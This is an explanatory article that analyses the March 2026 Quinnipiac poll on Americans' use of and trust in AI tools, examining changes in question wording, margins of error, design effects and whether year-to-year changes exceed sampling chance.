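# Rising AI use and low trust in the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll

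## What the poll found about AI use and trust

The Quinnipiac University Poll, run by Quinnipiac University in Connecticut since 1988, surveys Americans nationally and state by state on politics and public issues. In April 2025 and March 2026, it asked US adults about artificial intelligence (AI), including their use of AI tools such as ChatGPT. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, almost the same share as in 2025.

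### The two surveys

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between March 19 and 23, 2026. The university's School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business collaborated on the survey, and professors from both schools comment on the results in the release. The earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,562 adults between April 3 and 7 of that year. Both surveys used randomly generated phone numbers, so they compare separate samples of adults rather than tracking the same people over time.

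*A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, a checklist from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), advises reporters to find out who paid for a survey. Quinnipiac University pays for this poll and does not poll on behalf of candidates or organizations, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The poll is part of the university's marketing and communications office, which presumably wants news coverage for it, but wanting coverage is different from having a stake in whether Americans trust chatbots.

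Every figure from a sample comes with a margin of error, the range around the figure that allows for chance in who was sampled. Pollsters conventionally set it at 95% confidence, meaning that if they repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure for the whole population. The margin for the March 2026 survey is 3.3 points either way, which puts the share of adults who had used AI for research between 47.7% and 54.3% (calculated). "Calculated" marks figures worked out from Quinnipiac's published tables rather than printed in them. The margin covers only chance in sampling, not errors from confusing questions or from people shading their answers to a stranger on the phone.

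The April 2025 release gives a smaller margin, 2.5 points, but leaves out the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of a poll figure. The 2026 margin includes it, so the smaller 2025 margin doesn't show that the earlier survey was more precise. For registered voters in the April 2025 survey, the method sheet gives a margin of 2.6 points without the design effect and 3.4 with it (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025).

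### Use

In March 2026, interviewers read out eight activities and asked whether people had used AI tools for any of them. Four were also on the April 2025 list. The last column is calculated.

| Activity | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching topics of interest | 37% | 51% | +14 |
| Analyzing data | 17% | 27% | +10 |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% | +8 |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% | +3 |
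| Writing something | not asked | 28% | – |
| Medical advice | not asked | 20% | – |
| Personal advice | not asked | 15% | – |
| Companionship | not asked | 5% | – |
| Never used AI tools | 33% | 27% | −6 |

People could name more than one activity, so the columns add up to far more than 100%. The pollsters later dropped two items from the April 2025 list, writing emails (18%) and having conversations with AI (13%). These don't match "writing something" and "companionship" closely enough to show a trend, because an email is only one thing a person might have AI write, and many people converse with a chatbot without wanting its company.

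The change column is in percentage points. A rise from 37% to 51% is 14 points, but 51 is 38% more than 37 (calculated). Confusing the two units can make a change look much smaller or larger than it was. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) made this mistake with another result from the March survey. It reported "an 11% increase" in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share rose from 44% to 55%, which is an increase of 11 points, or 25% (calculated).

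AI use for research rose by the most percentage points. Use for data analysis grew more proportionally, by 59% (calculated), but from a base less than half as large. The 3-point difference for school or work projects could be due to sampling chance alone.

The share of adults who had never used AI tools (bottom row) fell by 6 points, while the share who had used them for research (top row) rose by 14. Taken at face value, these figures mean that newcomers can account for less than half of the rise in research use. The rest would have to come from people who already used AI for something else, or who said in 2025 that they used it but named none of the listed activities. However, the pollsters arrived at the "never used" figure differently in the two years, so the 6-point drop may not be exact.

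Quinnipiac also breaks down answers by group, such as age or income. In March 2026, 63% of adults born in 1997 or later had used AI for research, compared with 18% of those born from 1928 to 1945. The figure was 60% among people with a four-year college degree and 46% among those without one. Because each group is smaller than the whole sample, its margin of error is larger than the overall 3.3 points.

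### Trust

Interviewers worded the trust question the same way both times. They asked how much of the time people thought they could trust "the information generated by AI" and offered four answers.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

In each year, 4% gave no answer, and both columns add up to 101% because of rounding. The first two answers together make up high trust, which was 22% in April 2025 (calculated) and 21% in March 2026. The last two make up low trust, which was 75% in April 2025 (calculated) and 76% in March 2026. No answer moved by more than 3 points, and the Quinnipiac University Poll described the result as "largely unchanged".

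Some press coverage reported this flat trend as a decline. The Decoder titled its article *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, although the article itself calls the trust figures virtually unchanged. The headline may reflect other attitudes that did worsen over those eleven months. Besides the 11-point rise in people expecting more harm than good, the share who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Those are opinions about what AI will do to people's lives and work. Someone can worry more about losing a job to AI without trusting its answers less, and might even worry more because the answers are good.

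A later survey could cause a similar mix-up. On September 30, 2026, the pollsters released more AI results under the same main title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that survey, 74% of adults had not so much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. This is close to the 76% from March, but the March question was about trust in AI-generated information, so the two figures do not form a trend.

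Adding answers together also hides how mild the most common one was. By a wide margin, the most common reply was "only some of the time," and a person who gives it thinks AI information can be trusted on some occasions. *AI usage rises across US despite concerns over data centers, job impacts*, from Courthouse News, stated beneath its headline that more than two-thirds of Americans say they "don't trust" AI information. Only the 27% who answered "hardly ever" came close to saying that.

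The combined low-trust figure also doesn't show how answers differed by education. Low trust was almost identical among college graduates (77%, calculated) and people without a degree (76%, calculated), but 32% of those without a degree chose "hardly ever", compared with 19% of graduates. Graduates were also more likely to have used AI for research.

The poll found that half of Americans research with AI and 76% have low trust in it. Both figures are shares of all adults, so the 76% includes people who have never used an AI tool. The March 2026 tables do not break down trust by AI use, so they do not show what share of the people who research with AI have low trust in it.

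### Two readings from one university

"The contradiction between use and trust of AI is striking," Chetan Jaiswal, an associate professor of computer science at Quinnipiac, said in the March 2026 release. He added that Americans were adopting AI "with deep hesitation, not deep trust". Courthouse News and The Decoder both quoted him.

Brian O'Neill, another associate professor of computer science in the same school, had welcomed nearly the same trust figures a year earlier. In the Quinnipiac University Poll release of April 2025, O'Neill called it "reassuring" that a vast majority had low trust, because it pointed to "a healthy amount of skepticism" in people who use AI for research. O'Neill was worried about the use itself, arguing that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are text generators, not search engines, and were not designed to judge whether their text is correct.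 On this view, using AI for research was risky, but people's skepticism made the risk tolerable.

Jaiswal and O'Neill disagree about how use and trust are related. Jaiswal assumes that people normally use a source of information because they trust it, so rising use alongside flat trust is a "contradiction" that needs explaining. O'Neill assumes that people can, and should, doubt a source while using it. But skepticism protects people only if it changes what they do with an answer, for instance by prompting them to check it elsewhere, and the March 2026 questionnaire has no question about whether people check what AI tells them.

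### Trust and reliance

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish trust, a judgment about a system, from reliance, which is acting on a system's output. People can rely on a system whether or not they say they trust it. The distinction long predates chatbots. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior (reliance) if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not switch it on, for lack of time or because setting it up is more trouble than doing the job by hand.

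Lee and See give Jaiswal some support. They write that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, so it is reasonable to be surprised when a public takes up a technology without trusting it more. But in their account trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and newer work has found people using AI more than their trust in it would suggest. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students rated their human instructors as more credible than AI but turned to the AI more. Such interviews cannot show how common this pattern is among a country's adults, but they do show that it exists and that people can explain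 why they act this way.

One reason for the gap between use and trust is that trust tends to be a general impression, whereas people decide whether to rely on a system case by case. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, draws this contrast. The poll's trust question measures a general impression of everything AI generates. Someone who answers "only some of the time" may still have a good idea of when to trust it.

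The use question doesn't quite measure reliance either. The 51% who have used AI for research would include both someone who asks a chatbot about a town's history and believes none of the reply, and someone who copies the reply into a school report.

The question in the March 2026 survey that came closest to measuring reliance was a hypothetical one about medical scans. It asked whose information people would prefer to rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads scans more accurately than a human. Most respondents (81%) chose a combination of AI and human, while 14% chose the human alone and 3% the AI alone. O'Neill, commenting again in the 2026 release, took the wish for a human "second opinion" as a sign of the lack of trust found throughout the poll. That reading is reasonable, but 84% (calculated) were willing to rely on the AI at least in part, in a survey where 21% had high trust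 in AI information. Some of this willingness probably arose because respondents were told to assume the AI was more accurate, which a real patient could not do.

O'Neill's 2025 word "healthy" also needs a standard. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust in an AI tool's information would be calibrated if it matched how often the tool is right. By that standard, an answer of "only some of the time" could be wise or badly mistaken, depending on the tool and what people ask it, and the right answer can change from year to year as the tools change.

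## Reading the questions on use and trust

In March 2026, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people "whether you have used AI tools" for the activities on their list. "Have used" sets no time limit, so the 51% who have researched with AI would include someone who asked ChatGPT one research question in 2023 as well as someone who does research with it every morning. The 51% therefore measures ever-use, which means having used AI tools at least once. The March 2026 tables have no figure for regular use, which means use at a stated frequency, such as daily or weekly.

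The share of people who have ever used AI can be much larger than the share who use it regularly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, reported that about half used chatbots but only about a quarter used them daily. Pew's question, which began "Do you ever use", is narrower than Quinnipiac's because a person who tried a chatbot once and gave up should answer no. The Quinnipiac result can be accurately reported as "half of US adults have used AI to research a topic", but "half of Americans use AI for research" overstates it.

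### How the 2025 version differed

In April 2025, interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll first asked how often people used "AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot" and offered four answers: very often (16%), sometimes (25%), rarely (26%) and never (33%). They then read the list of activities only to people who had not chosen "never". The pollsters counted the rest as never-users and included them when calculating the percentages for each activity. In 2026, interviewers read the list to everyone and recorded "never used" only when a respondent volunteered it, as 27% did.

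The filter probably made the rise in research use look bigger than it was. It was worded in the present tense, so a person who had tried ChatGPT and dropped it could truthfully answer "never", and then had no chance to report having used it for research. In 2026 the same person could say yes. The product names may also have exaggerated the rise. People who had just heard the names of three chatbots would have had chatbots in mind, whereas "AI tools" alone might also suggest the AI summary at the top of a search page. But product names can also remind people of use they would otherwise forget, so the names' effect is less certain than the filter's.

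The changes affect the "never used" figure in opposite directions. People are more likely to choose an answer they have just heard than to volunteer one, so more than 27% would probably have said "never" in 2026 if the option had been offered. But the 2026 table has no row for "none of these", so a respondent who had used AI only to plan a holiday and answered "no, none of those" may have been counted as never having used it.

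The share giving no answer also fell, from 11% to 4%. In 2025, these people had just told the interviewer they used AI tools but then named no activity. They made up 26% of rare users but only 5% of those who used the tools very often, which suggests that many had too little experience to fit any category. In 2026, respondents had a longer list of activities to say yes to and could say they had never used AI.

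After subtracting never-users and people who gave no answer, the share of adults who named at least one activity rose from 56% to 69% (calculated). A drop in never-users accounts for 6 of those 13 points, and a drop in people giving no answer accounts for the other 7. If all 7 points went to research, they would account for half of the 14-point rise in research use. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the rise could depend on the way interviewers asked the question, which is a separate issue from whether the rise exceeds chance.

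### The workplace trap

The two surveys also seem to show that a fifth of workers stopped using AI on the job in a year when every other kind of use in the poll rose. In April 2025, employed people were asked how often they used AI tools to help them do their work, and they answered very often (7%), sometimes (20%), rarely (25%) or never (47%). That means 52% used AI at work at least rarely (calculated). In March 2026 the question was "Are you using AI to help you do your job, or not?" and 32% said yes.

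The fall comes from comparing two different questions. An accountant who had AI draft a couple of letters last year would answer "rarely" to the 2025 question, but could reasonably answer no to "are you using AI" in 2026, because the wording suggests a current practice. Counting 2025's rare users as a no turns the fall into a rise from 27% to 32%. The 2025 columns below are calculated.

| Employed adults | 2025: at least rarely | 2025: sometimes or very often | 2026: "using AI" |
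|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% | 32% |
| White-collar | 68% | 41% | 49% |
| Blue-collar | 39% | 14% | 18% |
| Four-year degree | 64% | 38% | 50% |
| No degree | 44% | 19% | 22% |

In every row, the 2026 figure lies between the two 2025 figures. This could be because frequent use grew, or because use stayed the same and some rare users said yes. The tables don't show which explanation is right, so it isn't safe to report either a rise or a fall in workplace use from them.

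A much larger survey makes a collapse very unlikely. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 US employees how often they used AI in their jobs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, half used it at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly, the highest share Gallup had recorded. The share counted as AI users in the same sample therefore differs by 22 points (calculated), depending on how frequent the use must be.

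### Use that the poll misses

Some people use AI without thinking of it as using an AI tool, most clearly when they search the web. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) drew on the browsing records of 900 adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Of the same adults, 13% visited an AI tool such as ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online*. Days later, a third of Quinnipiac's respondents said they never used AI tools, though many of them had probably seen one of these summaries.

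In February 2026, 60% of adults told Pew that they read AI summaries in search results, and 49% said they used chatbots. At least 11% of adults therefore read the summaries without using a chatbot (calculated). Probably not many of them would have told Quinnipiac that they had used AI for research. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which gives the full questions and answers from that survey, includes an open question about the first type of AI that comes to mind. In response, 29% of adults named chatbots and 3% named search engines.

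Something similar happens at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compared workers' reports of using generative AI with employers' reports of using AI. In some industries, employers reported high use and workers reported low use, probably because the AI ran in back-end systems that workers never saw. A few industries showed the reverse, perhaps because employees used chatbots without their firms' knowledge.

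How much of this is an undercount depends on what should count as using AI. iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (2025) describes a Gallup and Telescope survey, which found that 99% of Americans had used a product involving AI in the past week and that about two-thirds did not realize it. A definition that wide is of little help because it makes nearly everyone a user. Jaiswal's "contradiction" is about people who choose to use AI despite low trust. Scrolling past an AI summary to reach the links doesn't contradict low trust, so Quinnipiac's narrower question is better for examining Jaiswal's point.

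Some people who know they use AI may not want to admit it, especially to a live interviewer on the phone. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In a follow-up survey, students said that admitting to AI use could make them seem lazy or unable to do the work.

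The 30-point gap is the most that students could be underreporting their own AI use, and the true amount may be much smaller. As The Hechinger Report pointed out, students may overestimate how much their peers use AI, as they often do with drinking and drugs. Asking about other people is one of several techniques for getting around embarrassment, and *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that common techniques sometimes fail by confusing people or by making a topic seem more sensitive.

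*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) provides better evidence because it gave a random group of students access to AI and compared what they reported with their ChatGPT logs. The reports and logs broadly agreed on whether students used AI and on the most common purpose, having concepts explained. But students reported using it to draft and edit text less often than the logs showed. If adults behave similarly, Quinnipiac's 28% for "writing something for you" is more likely to be too low than its 51% for research, since few people would be ashamed of using AI for research.

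There is also little sign that people hid their AI use from Quinnipiac's interviewers. In March 2026, 20% said they had used AI for medical advice and 5% for companionship. Pew, which surveyed mostly online, got 20% and 4% of all adults a month earlier. Pew asked about current habits, which should lower its figures somewhat, so the match doesn't rule out some reluctance on the phone. But widespread underreporting would have been hard to miss on an item like companionship.

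People can also honestly misjudge how much they use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would rather do simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, alone or with AI. That group chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. The study compared preferences and behavior in different people and didn't test memory, but it gives some reason to doubt people's estimates of how often they use AI. Answers about whether people have ever used AI are less prone to this error, because remembering one occasion is enough to answer yes.

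The 51% figure probably somewhat underestimates how many people have ever got information from AI, but is a reasonably good estimate of how many deliberately sought it. If more people had learned by 2026 that the summary above their search results was AI, some of the rise since 2025 would come from people recognizing AI rather than from new use.

### The trust question, phrase by phrase

The trust question begins "How much of the time", so respondents answer with a frequency. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, but a respondent can answer this question with no particular attitude. Someone who thinks chatbots are good on history and poor on medicine could choose "only some of the time" as an estimate of reliability. Another person could choose it to express suspicion of the whole technology, and both would count toward the 76% with low trust.

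Respondents estimate how often they "can trust" something, which is a stricter standard than how often it is right. Suppose a tool answers correctly four times in five and its errors look just like its correct answers. A respondent might say that the tool is right most of the time but that they can trust it only some of the time, because they cannot tell which answers to believe.

The phrase "the information generated by AI" covers both a paid chatbot's answer about tax law and an invented news photo. In Pew's open question about what people think of first when they think of AI, 7% of adults named images and videos and another 8% named robots and science fiction, so some Quinnipiac respondents very likely had fake images in mind. Later in the March 2026 interview, 28% said that they had shared a video and then found out that AI had generated it. Someone with that experience who answered "hardly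 ever" may have been judging online fakes rather than chatbot accuracy.

The four answers include no middle option such as "about half the time". A person who thinks AI is right about half the time will probably choose "only some", because "most" is too high. The word "only" also gives that answer a negative slant. Quinnipiac's tables shorten the label to "Some of the time", so anyone who quotes it from the tables will make the answer sound milder than the one people heard.

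Interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer to the trust question, even to people who had never used an AI tool, and just 4% declined to choose. The share without a real view on trust is surely higher than that, judging by another question in the same interview. Interviewers asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests and offered the option of not knowing enough to say, which 46% chose in March 2026. That subject is harder, so the share without a real view on trust could be much smaller than 46%.

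### The same kind of scale applied to government

Since 1958, pollsters have asked Americans a very similar question about how much of the time they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The top two answers are "just about always" and "most of the time". *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports the latest result, from September 2025, when 2% chose the first and 15% the second. The combined 17% is slightly lower than the 21% for AI in March 2026.

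Low figures on this kind of scale are ordinary in the United States today, so 21% does not prove a special hostility to AI. The share of Americans who trust the government at least most of the time has not been above 30% since 2007. The scale does not force people toward low answers, since that share was 77% in 1964.

It is less clear what such a scale measures. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether low trust in government means rejecting the system or disliking the people who currently run it. The figures by party support the second view, at least for changes from one president to the next. In May 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government at least most of the time. By September 2025, under a Republican, the figures were 9% and 26%. Bell notes that the president's party has consistently been the more trusting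 one since the 1970s. People's answers evidently depend a good deal on who they picture when they hear "the government in Washington".

Answers about AI may likewise depend on what people picture, whether a chatbot, a fake video or the head of an AI company. But they differ almost not at all by party. In March 2026, high trust in AI information was 19% among Republicans, 20% among Democrats and 21% among independents (calculated). The comparison with trust in government is also loose, because trusting government "to do what is right" involves motives and values, while a question about information is at least partly about accuracy, which people can check.

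### Trust and expected harm

Trust in information from AI is separate from worry about AI's effects. The share of respondents with low trust barely changed between the surveys, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%.

Most of that 11-point rise corresponds to a drop in the share with no opinion, which fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good than harm fell by 4 points, from 38% to 34%. These net changes cannot show who changed their mind, but they look more like undecided people becoming negative than like optimists turning against AI.

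Within generations, changes in trust also did not follow the rise in worry. Among Generation X, born from 1965 to 1980, the share expecting more harm rose from 42% to 57%, while the share with low trust rose from 74% to 77% (calculated). Among baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1964, the share expecting more harm rose from 51% to 58%, while the share with low trust fell from 84% to 81% (calculated). The changes in trust are small for groups of this size.

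The harm question was worded the same in both years, but its position in the interview changed. In 2025 it came straight after the questions on use, when AI users had just gone through what they did with it. In 2026 it came before the use question and after questions on how excited and how concerned people were about AI. That order could have made harms easier to think of and benefits harder. The trust question also moved. In 2025 it came straight after a question about how much people knew about AI, and in 2026 it came after the questions on excitement, concern and the pace of development. If the new order made people gloomier, this barely showed in their answers on trust.

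Another comparison from the same set of questions is unreliable because the wording changed. In April 2025, 24% expected AI to do more harm than good for "medical advances". In March 2026, 45% expected this for "health care". The difference doesn't establish that fear of medical AI nearly doubled, because "health care" also includes hospitals, bills and insurers, and 71% were already uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims in 2025.

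## Testing whether use rose and trust held steady

Even if the pollsters had asked identical questions in both years, the answers would have differed a little because each survey reached a different random set of adults. Whether chance could explain the 14-point rise in research use, or hide a real change in trust, depends on how the pollsters drew and adjusted their samples.

### How the pollsters built the samples

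Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* describes the usual procedure. The pollsters buy randomly generated phone numbers from Dynata, a company that supplies survey samples, so unlisted numbers are as likely to come up as listed ones. Interviewers dial both landlines and cell phones, mostly between 5 and 9 p.m. in the respondent's time zone, and try an unanswered number at least three times. When they reach a landline, they ask for the adult whose birthday is next, because otherwise they would mostly interview whoever tends to answer the phone.

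The March 2026 release gives no details of weighting, which makes some respondents count for more than others so that the sample matches the population. A method sheet from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives those details for a May survey. The pollsters interviewed 1,316 adults in English or Spanish, 1,184 of them on cell phones. They weighted the sample to census figures for region, gender, age, education and race, to the results of the 2024 presidential election, and to the party balance in their own recent polls.

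The Quinnipiac University Poll sheet for April 2025 lists only the census weights and mentions only English. If the March 2026 survey followed the May pattern, the method changed between the two AI surveys. The new party weights can't have mattered much for research use or high trust, because both differed little between Republicans, Democrats and independents. If a tenth of the sample changed from Republicans to independents, research use would rise by 0.6 points and high trust by 0.2 (calculated). The effect of adding Spanish interviews is harder to judge, because the tables don't report them separately.

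### What the method guards against

Random dialing prevents people from volunteering for the survey. In a poll that anyone can join online, people with strong feelings about AI could sign up in large numbers and skew the result. ABC News' *Sampling Error*, a guide to the network's polling standards, says no margin of sampling error can be calculated for opt-in internet panels. Phoning also reaches people who are seldom online, who presumably use AI least and whom a web survey would tend to miss.

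But most people whom pollsters try to reach never take part. Quinnipiac's method sheets don't include a response rate, though Pew Research Center's February survey on AI gives an idea of the scale. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 87% of invited panel members responded. The rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

Weighting only partly corrects this. If too few people without a degree answer, pollsters can give more weight to those who do, but they can't correct for differences between the people without a degree who take the survey and those who hang up. People who hang up may be more suspicious in general, and of AI too, in which case the true share with low trust would be above 76%. If the same sort of people hung up in both years, both figures would be off by about the same amount, but the change between them would still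 be roughly right.

The bias could also have shifted if AI enthusiasts became more willing to take the call, but two results make that less likely. The share of respondents who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026 (calculated), and the share who thought AI affected their daily lives a lot was 21% both times. A sample with many more enthusiasts would probably have produced higher figures. These results don't rule out a shift, though, since people may judge their own knowledge more strictly as the subject grows.

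Income differences between the samples could also distort the comparison, because richer people use AI more and the pollsters do not weight by income. If the 2026 sample happened to be richer, it would show more research use even if nobody had changed their habits. This cannot be the main explanation, because the tables show that research use rose within every income band: by 14 points in households earning under $50,000, 13 in the next band, 10 in the one above, and 21 in those earning over $200,000 (calculated). It also rose among men and women, in every generation, and among supporters of both parties.

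### The political questions that came first

In March 2026, respondents answered 15 questions about President Trump, the two parties, the war with Iran and household finances before any about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll published those 15 in *More Voters Think War With Iran Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). The last was how hard it would be to pay an unexpected $1,000 bill right away, and 51% of registered voters said it would be very or somewhat difficult.

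The lead-in questions in April 2025 were different. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Voters More Than 3 to 1 See Trump’s Tariffs Hurting U.S. Economy* (2025) lists all 17, including one on whether Elon Musk had too much power. The last two were about officials who had discussed air strikes in a group chat on the messaging service Signal that accidentally included a magazine editor.

Earlier questions can affect later answers, and here they could have biased the measured change in trust in either direction. Questions about the Signal story may have made people unusually wary of technology in 2025, which would hide a real fall in trust since then. Or questions about unpaid bills may have made people more negative about everything in 2026, which would hide a rise. We can't tell from the published tables, because everyone in a given year heard the questions in the same order. Mood should have less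 effect on whether people say they have used AI for research, because that is a question of fact.

### Working out the design effect

Chance, unlike these other errors, can be measured. In a simple random sample, where everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and pollsters normally publish that widest value. For 1,397 people it comes to 2.62 points.

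The Quinnipiac University Poll reported a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points for March 2026, compared with 2.62 for a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect is (3.3 ÷ 2.62)², or about 1.58 (calculated). Because 3.3 is rounded, the design effect could be anywhere from 1.54 to 1.63.

Weighting reduces precision because it makes the result depend more on some respondents than on others. If a few dozen young men without degrees are weighted to represent many more, chance quirks in their answers shift the total more than they would in an unweighted sample. With a design effect of 1.58, Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 (calculated).

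Other Quinnipiac margins imply a similar design effect. The margin for the 1,191 registered voters in the same March survey was 3.6 points, which implies 1.61, and the May survey's margin implies 1.58 again (both calculated). The Marist Poll (2025), run by Marist University, published a much lower design effect of 1.19 for an AI survey of 1,542 adults, with a margin of 2.7 points. Marist's figures are therefore more precise for their sample size, but not necessarily more accurate, since a low design effect can come from a well-balanced sample or from leaving imbalances uncorrected.

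For April 2025, the formula gives 2.48 points for 1,562 people, which confirms that the 2.5 published by the Quinnipiac University Poll leaves out the design effect. The polling firm Langer Research Associates notes that many public polls understate their margins by leaving it out, and AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that the increase from design effects can be substantial. With a design effect of 1.58, the 2025 margin would be 3.1 points. The two margins published for registered voters that April imply a slightly higher design effect of 1.69, which would make the margin 3.2 points (all calculated).

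### Testing the changes

A reader might be tempted to hold the published 3.3 points against the change from one year to the next. But that margin belongs to a single figure in a single survey. A change involves two samples, each with its own error, and Pew Research Center cautions that the margin for a difference between two polls may be larger than people think. The formula adds the two variances:

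margin of change = 1.96 × √( D₁p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + D₂p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

D is the design effect, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second surveys. For research use, p₁ is 0.37 and p₂ is 0.51. With D at 1.58 in both years, the two terms under the root are about 0.00024 and 0.00028. The square root of their sum is 0.0228, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The table applies the same calculation to the main results. A change larger than its margin is unlikely to come from sampling chance alone.

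| Share of adults | Change in points, 2025 to 2026 | Margin of change | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for research | +14 | ±4.5 | Yes |
| Used AI to analyze data | +10 | ±3.7 | Yes |
| Used AI to create images | +8 | ±3.6 | Yes |
| Used AI for school or work projects | +3 | ±4.0 | No |
| Never used AI tools | −6 | ±4.1 | Yes |
| High trust | −1 | ±3.7 | No |
| Can trust AI information "hardly ever" | +3 | ±4.0 | No |
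| Expect more harm than good in daily life | +11 | ±4.5 | Yes |
| Expect fewer jobs | +14 | ±4.3 | Yes |

Using 1.69 for 2025 would widen these margins by 0.1 points at most and change none of the verdicts.

Research use rose 14 points, about three times the margin of 4.5, so chance is not a serious explanation. The true rise, as the two surveys measured it, was probably between 9.5 and 18.5 points. The changed questions are a bigger worry. The drop in people giving no answer could have added up to 7 points, but the remaining 7 would still exceed the margin. For the rise to disappear, the whole fall in never-users would also have to come from the new wording, and every one of those people would have to have used AI for research, which is possible but very hard to believe.

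The evidence for a fall in never-users is weaker. The drop exceeds its margin of error by less than 2 points, and that doesn't account for people in 2026 having to volunteer the answer. Reports should say that the share "appears to have fallen".

The drop in never-users from 33% to 27% also shows why checking whether two ranges overlap is a poor test of change. With the overall margins of 3.1 and 3.3 points, the share would run from 29.9% to 36.1% in 2025 and from 23.7% to 30.3% in 2026, so the ranges overlap slightly. But a single true share could fit both ranges only if the first survey came out about 3 points too high and the second about 3 points too low, and two errors that large in opposite directions are less likely than one. The overall margins are also a little too wide here, because they are calculated for figures near 50%.

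Comparisons within groups need even more caution. High trust fell from 28% to 24% among men and rose from 15% to 17% among women (calculated). The pollsters don't publish the number of men they interviewed. If men were about half of each sample, the margin of error for the change among them is between 5 and 6 points (calculated), so the 4-point fall could be due to chance and isn't good evidence that men are losing faith in AI. The poll also covers many groups, and about one in twenty comparisons should exceed its margin by chance even when nothing has really changed.

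### Where the 14 points came from

There are two possible reasons why more people used AI for research in 2026: more people used AI at all, or people who used it turned to it for research more often. Simple arithmetic can separate the two.

If everyone not counted as never having used AI tools is a user, 67% of adults were users in 2025 and 73% were in 2026. The share of adults who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, which is a rise from 55% to 70% of users. If the share of users who research had stayed at 55%, the 6 extra points of users would have added about 3 points to research use. The other 11 points or so come from the rise in that share (all calculated). Applying the 2026 share to the extra users instead gives about 4 points and 10.

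On this reading, what people did with AI changed more than how many had tried it. For example, someone who had used a chatbot to write a birthday poem in 2025 was more likely by 2026 to have also asked it a question.

The split depends heavily, though, on how the calculation treats people who gave no answer to the list of activities, who made up 11% of adults in 2025 and 4% in 2026. It counts them as users who did no research, but some may have done research and not said so. If they are not counted as users in either year, the remaining users, who named at least one activity, grew from 56% to 69% of adults, and the share of them who had used AI for research rose from 66% to 74%. About 9 of the 14 points then come from more people naming any activity and about 5 from more research among them (calculated).

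So the tables don't show which source was larger. In both versions, research became more common among users by more than chance would explain. The increase was 15 points in the first, with a margin of about 5, and 8 points in the second, with a similar margin (calculated).

Even with better treatment of missing answers, the split would have another limit. Some 2026 users had taken up AI since the first survey, and they may have been especially likely to use it for research, perhaps because a search-like question is an easy first thing to try. If so, these newcomers accounted for more than 3 of the points, and existing users changed their habits less than the split implies.

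### How much trust could have changed unnoticed

Rounding alone could have produced the 1-point fall in high trust. Given the margin of error, the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 2.7. A 4.7-point fall would be large for this group because it would mean a net loss of more than a fifth of the people with high trust (calculated).

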